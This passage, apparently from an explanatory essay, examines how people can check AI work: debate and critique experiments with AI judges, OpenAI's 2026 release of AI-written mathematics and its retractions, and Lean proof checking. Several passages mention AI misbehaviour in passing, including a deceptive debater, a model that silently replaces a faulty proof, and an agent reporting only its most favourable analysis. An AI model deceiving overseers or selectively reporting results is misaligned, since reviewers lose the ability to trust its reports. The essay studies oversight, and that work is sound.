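Elasky and colleagues showed judges either the answer alone, the answer with the solver's defence of it, or the answer with one critique from another copy of the solver. The critic could agree or disagree with the answer. The table shows the judges' two kinds of error as shares of all answers.

| Solver and judge | Error | Answer alone | With defence | With one critique |
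|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | Accepted a wrong answer | 13.3% | 18.3% | 9.2% |
| | Rejected a right answer | 10.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | Accepted a wrong answer | 16.0% | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| | Rejected a right answer | 21.0% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Larger Qwen pair, programming | Accepted a wrong answer | 17.0% | 16.0% | 7.9% |
| | Rejected a right answer | 4.7% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
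| gpt-oss pair, programming | Accepted a wrong answer | 13.0% | 13.5% | 14.9% |
| | Rejected a right answer | 3.7% | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| Smaller Qwen pair, programming | Accepted a wrong answer | 11.3% | 13.3% | 11.1% |
| | Rejected a right answer | 13.8% | 10.3% | 11.4% |

On the puzzles, the defence helped judges recognise right answers but also led them to accept more wrong ones. Judges still made fewer errors overall because the solver was right more often than not. This could be a bad trade-off for an approver who worries more about accepting one bad plan than about causing several needless delays.

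*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, updated June 2026) says that a full defence causes much more false agreement in the less capable pairs. The table doesn't support this for programming and puzzles. False agreement rose most in the Opus and Gemini pairs and hardly changed in the two weaker pairs, gpt-oss and the smaller Qwen models. The claim may be true for mathematics problems, where adding a defence lowered the overall scores of both weaker pairs. But the larger Qwen pair's scores also fell, and the post doesn't say how often judges wrongly agreed on those problems.

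One critique substantially reduced errors in the first three pairs. Further rebuttals between the solver and critic made no measurable difference, and the judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. The programming judges also did not improve when a second solver gave and defended its own answer without seeing the first solver's work. The critique seems to help by giving the judge something specific to test.

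In one programming task, a program had to build a tree with a given number of points, in which the sizes of all the subtrees added up to a given total. The judge ran the program on the examples supplied with the task, saw that it worked, and accepted it. A critic then pointed out that the smallest possible total for three points is 5, but the program would also accept 3 or 4. The judge tried one of those values and saw the program fail.

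The gpt-oss and smaller Qwen judges gained little from the critiques. Their critics were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges often summarised a critique instead of testing it. One gpt-oss judge dismissed a correct objection by claiming that the program handled a special case, but the program had no code for it. When the team gave the larger Qwen solver a stronger judge, the critique also helped much less, because the judge could find more of the errors itself.

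In the Opus pair, the critic seldom objected to a right answer, but it endorsed 24 of the solver's 47 wrong ones. Judges also tended to follow their critic. The larger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identified correctly, fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when it was wrong. An official who asks a fresh copy of her AI for one critique may therefore get most of the benefit of a longer debate, but only if she tests any objection and doesn't assume that an answer is right because the critic didn't object. The gap between judging and criticising also suggests that a critic may detect a flaw but be unable to name one she can test.

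### A dispute over the score

Elasky and colleagues compared their formats mainly by macro-F1, the average of the judge's scores on right answers and on wrong answers. The score for right answers is twice the number the judge correctly accepted, divided by the sum of that doubled number and all the judge's errors. The score for wrong answers uses the same formula, with correct rejections in place of correct acceptances.

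A commenter objected that this measure favours judges who accept and reject answers about equally often, even if they are only guessing. When half the answers are right, a judge who accepts 50% of them at random scores about 0.50, while one who accepts 90% at random scores only about 0.40. Since a single adviser makes judges more likely to accept answers, debate could score higher than a single adviser without helping judges tell right answers from wrong ones.

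In their reply, the researchers said that accuracy has the opposite fault, because it rewards a judge for always agreeing with an adviser who is usually right. Their example was the Opus judge, which they said always agreed with its adviser and would therefore get 60.8% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. Their own table gives that judge a macro-F1 of 0.615. The error rates in their preprint explain the higher score. The judge accepted 69 of 72 right answers and rejected 14 of 47 wrong ones, so it had a strong bias toward agreeing with its adviser but did so only 86% of the time.

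The researchers then recalculated the results with Youden's J, the share of right answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A judge that guesses scores zero on average, however often it accepts answers. For the Opus pair, J was about 0.26 with one adviser (69/72 − 33/47) and 0.52 with debate. Debate still had a significant advantage in all five combinations of models and subject where the researchers had originally reported one, and it also improved accuracy in those five. The main result held, but the objection to macro-F1 was fair, and the researchers said they would change the preprint.

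The commenter also argued that a critic free to agree isn't really an opponent, so the experiment doesn't test whether debate works against a deceptive AI. That limits the experiment's value for debate research, but such a critic is more relevant to an official with an honest AI.

### From a short story to a grid plan

In the story experiment, human advisers revealed an average of 5.8% of the text. That was often enough because an honest adviser knew which passages answered the question. The same share of the grid plan would be about 59 of its 1,024 claims, but an AI that hasn't detected the false claim can't choose 59 that are sure to include it.

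These experiments also needed short questions with known answers so that researchers could score the judges. Judges could often get half of the answers right by guessing. The programming tasks come closest to testing whether a judge can find a hidden flaw, since a program may pass every example and fail in one unusual case. But the judge could see the whole program and knew what it was supposed to do. None of the experiments gave people a long argument with one false step that their adviser also believed.

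People can also make mistakes while checking, but the mathematical guarantees for spot-checks and debate mostly treat the human's judgement as correct by definition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) calls for two error rates: how often a check would pass a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Even a modest rate of human error matters over a long path. If the official misjudges 5% of the steps she checks, and her mistakes are independent, she has only about a 57% chance of getting all eleven judgements on one path right.

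A closer test would give people a long plan with a single false claim that the AI believes. One group could question the AI for an hour while another spent the hour on random checks. Researchers could then count how many people in each group found the false claim and how many rejected a sound plan.

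## What happens when experts must check long AI-written proofs and papers?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems, written largely by a model that nobody outside the company could use. Checking them is a far larger job for mathematicians than any in these experiments. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Reading the results takes much longer. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes one paper of 199 pages and reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems, published work on 372, and claims to have fully solved 63% of those.

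About 42% of the main results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that OpenAI's documentation warned that some of the others could have problems. OpenAI had been more careful with a smaller release in August. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company helped to formalise the proofs in Lean and takes responsibility for their correctness.

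### What mathematicians found

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found the error in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The three manuscripts had no Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a claim.

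Seventeen manuscripts are about 2.4% of the release, but this counts only errors found within four days. thezvi argues that the model's own checking must be fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would otherwise have found more. This is some evidence, but its strength depends on how much of the material they had read. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts close to his specialty. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the part of the release without Lean proofs.

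Some of the papers are hard even to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. He could not tell whether the proof was right or wrong.

Several results also depend on one another. One paper claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three results had an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be only about 73%. A reader who found the 62 pages sound would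 still need to check the other two results to confirm the claim.

By late November, nobody had verified the claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times article. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said there that the result had simplified his work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. Until someone verifies the proof, anyone who builds on the result is trusting it without having evaluated it.

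Outside mathematicians could not cross-examine the model that wrote the papers, because OpenAI had not released it. The company published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families of results. The mathematician in Information Age asked a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its answer described one of the best-known results as "a serious hallucination". This answer doesn't identify a false step for an expert to check. A model trained when the problem was still open might give the same answer about a correct proof.

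### A mistake that survived seven years

Human mathematicians have sincerely believed flawed proofs too. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, described one of his own in his 2014 essay *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*. The proof was in a paper he wrote in 1992–93, which became the basis for much of his later work. Several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their research without noticing the flaw.

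In 1999–2000, Voevodsky lectured on the material at the Institute for Advanced Study, while his colleague Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma contained a mistake and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. He proved a weaker lemma that was enough for all the applications, and published the corrected argument in 2006.

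If someone had asked him in 1996 whether the lemma was true, he would have honestly said yes. Asking which steps he was least sure of might not have helped, since he had no particular reason to doubt this one. The mistake was found because he had to go through the whole argument with someone who was checking all of it.

Another of Voevodsky's mistakes is even closer to the physics debates. Around 1990, he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem in an abstract area of geometry. In 1998, Carlos Simpson posted an argument that the theorem was false, but he couldn't say which step of their proof was wrong, so it was unclear whether the mistake was in their proof or in Simpson's argument. Voevodsky believed that he and Kapranov were right until the autumn of 2013. By then he had become a leading advocate of having computers check proofs.

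### How a proof checker works

To use a proof checker such as Lean, an author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. Each term keeps one definition throughout, so nobody could use "the iceberg's displacement" in two senses. The proof may start only from a few basic assumptions, called axioms, and from theorems Lean has already checked. Each step after that must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule.

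For example, suppose one line of a proof establishes A and another establishes that A implies B. A rule then allows the author to conclude B. But if the A in the second line has a minus sign where the first has a plus sign, the two lines don't match and Lean rejects the proof. A referee who is tired or trusts the author may miss that sign on page 140. Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check, compares every symbol in the same way throughout the proof.

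This removes the problem of the hidden flaw. In the formal example with 1,024 leaves, the dishonest debater would have to supply a Lean proof of each leaf. One leaf is false, so it has no proof unless the axioms contradict one another. Lean would reject the argument even though neither debater knew which leaf was false. In the RSA-2048 example, the dishonest debater would have to prove that the number has no factor below X and none above it, which is impossible because one of the two claims is false.

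A single wrong step usually invalidates a mathematical proof, so random checks are of little use. The proof assistant Lean checks every step, even if there are a billion. A longer proof needs more computer time but no more of the reader's attention.

The extra work falls on whoever writes the formal proof. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down. According to Mediafax, OpenAI's AI agents reached the result after about 88 hours and took another 17 to write the Lean proof and check it. Most of the October results had no complete Lean proof when the papers came out.

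Lean can also reject a true conclusion because its proof is incomplete. An expert may be 99.9% sure of a step, but Lean treats it as missing until somebody proves it. Authors can mark a gap with the word "sorry" and continue, or add an unproved claim as an extra axiom. A reader must therefore check that the finished proof contains neither, and Lean can help by listing every assumption the proof depends on.

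### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

Once Lean has accepted a proof, people still have to decide whether it proves the theorem they wanted. This can be quick. The 199-page paper claims that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a certain region. The formal version of this claim is only nine lines long and uses the definition of the function in Lean's standard library. Leech and colleagues note that someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check, and they see little room for trickery in nine lines.

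Four days after the release, they also wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements match the original problems. A Lean proof does not settle an open problem until somebody has confirmed this match. If 42% of the 372 problems have complete Lean proofs, there are about 156 statements to compare. At an hour each, this would take one person roughly four weeks, although nobody is an expert in all the fields involved.

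Even a short statement can be misleading. Suppose the city official's AI proves in Lean that the grid's supply minus the city's demand is never less than zero, which sounds like a guarantee that the city will have enough power. Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) have no negative values, so Lean defines 80 − 100 as 0 when both are natural numbers. If the AI wrote supply and demand this way, the theorem is true of every possible grid, including one with no power stations, so the proof is correct but gives no information about the plan.

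The official could discover this without knowing Lean by asking, "Is your theorem also true of a grid that supplies 80 megawatts to a city that needs 100?" An honest AI would answer that it is, and she would then know that the theorem doesn't mean what she thought. She could also ask the AI to prove in Lean that the inadequate grid fails the requirement. The AI couldn't do so with the faulty statement, and Lean would check any proof it offered, so this request would be useful even if she didn't trust the AI.

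She could also ask whether anything satisfies the theorem's assumptions. If nothing does, the theorem is true but applies to nothing. She could then ask how the formal statement is weaker than the sentence in the AI's summary. These questions concern a few lines, so she has time to follow up each answer, whereas questions about the grid plan itself could concern any of its 1,024 claims.

The statement of a new kind of theorem may need many more lines. Lean's library already defines the zeta function, but not a reliable power supply or a workable building sequence. The AI would have to write those definitions, and a mistake in one would change the meaning of the theorem. If its definition of a workable sequence ignored transformer deliveries, a correct proof could still describe a plan that crews can't carry out. Asking the AI about the definition would help if it knew that deliveries mattered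 and had left them out as a simplification, but not if it had overlooked them.

If the definitions are right, Lean could take over part of the official's work. The original plan required 2,047 judgements. Of these, 1,023 were about whether two lower claims establish the one above, which Lean can check. She would still have to judge the 1,024 claims at the bottom, because a proof can be valid even if it starts from a misprinted transformer rating.

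### When the paper and the formal proof differ

A Lean proof can also be correct while the accompanying paper is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the school-level theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. At x = 0, this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Lean accepted it, which confirms the theorem but not the faulty proof. An honest AI would admit that it had changed the argument if the user asked.

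The team found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its derivatives using four more derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code uses five, so it is weaker, and its proof is different. Anyone who wants to use the paper's lemma elsewhere therefore has to check the paper's own proof instead of relying on the Lean check. Another estimate in the paper also differs from its Lean version.

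Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the paper is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes that the Lean code describes a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatches are a reason not to treat a Lean proof as a check of the paper beside it, which is a separate question from whether the theorem is true. *Slopocalypse*, a post on Peter Woit's blog, goes further than the mismatches justify by taking the doubts about Navier–Stokes as a reason to question the Lean proofs in the October release too.

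Astra, an AI, helped document one of the mismatches. The team told it that they were worried about the lemma and asked it to point out any discrepancies. In 3 minutes and 24 seconds, it reported that the paper used four derivatives and the Lean code used five, and it gave the page and line numbers so that a person could check both. Cross-examination is most useful in cases like this, where the question is narrow and the answer is easy to check. But the team had already chosen the lemma, so the example doesn't show that Astra would have found the mismatch if they had asked about the whole paper.

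No method can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical writing is, in general, even harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't prevent experts from checking a particular nine-line statement, but they can't expect a program to always get the comparison right.

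### Research without a proof checker

When there is no formal proof, experts have to read the argument. In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in physics, has a sound foundation. It has not published the proof. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced the proof is correct before it is published. Outside mathematicians therefore cannot check it, and the result is still only a claim.

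In most other fields, researchers can't turn their conclusions into theorems. Suppose an AI agent takes a question in machine learning, writes the software, runs the experiments and drafts a paper. Experts could have good reason to reject the paper even if all the software works.

A computer can partly check the engineering in such a project, because a program either runs or crashes. No program can confirm that an experiment answers the question or that the data support the conclusion. Experts who had studied the same question could compare the paper with their own work, but an approver normally has no such work.

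Questioning an honest agent about its research works best for revealing faults the agent knows about. Suppose it ran five analyses and reported only the most favourable one. If a reviewer asked what else it had tried, the agent would disclose the other four, and the reviewer could discount the result within minutes. But if the agent sincerely thought a weak comparison was fair, it would defend the comparison, and the reviewer would need enough knowledge of the field to disagree.
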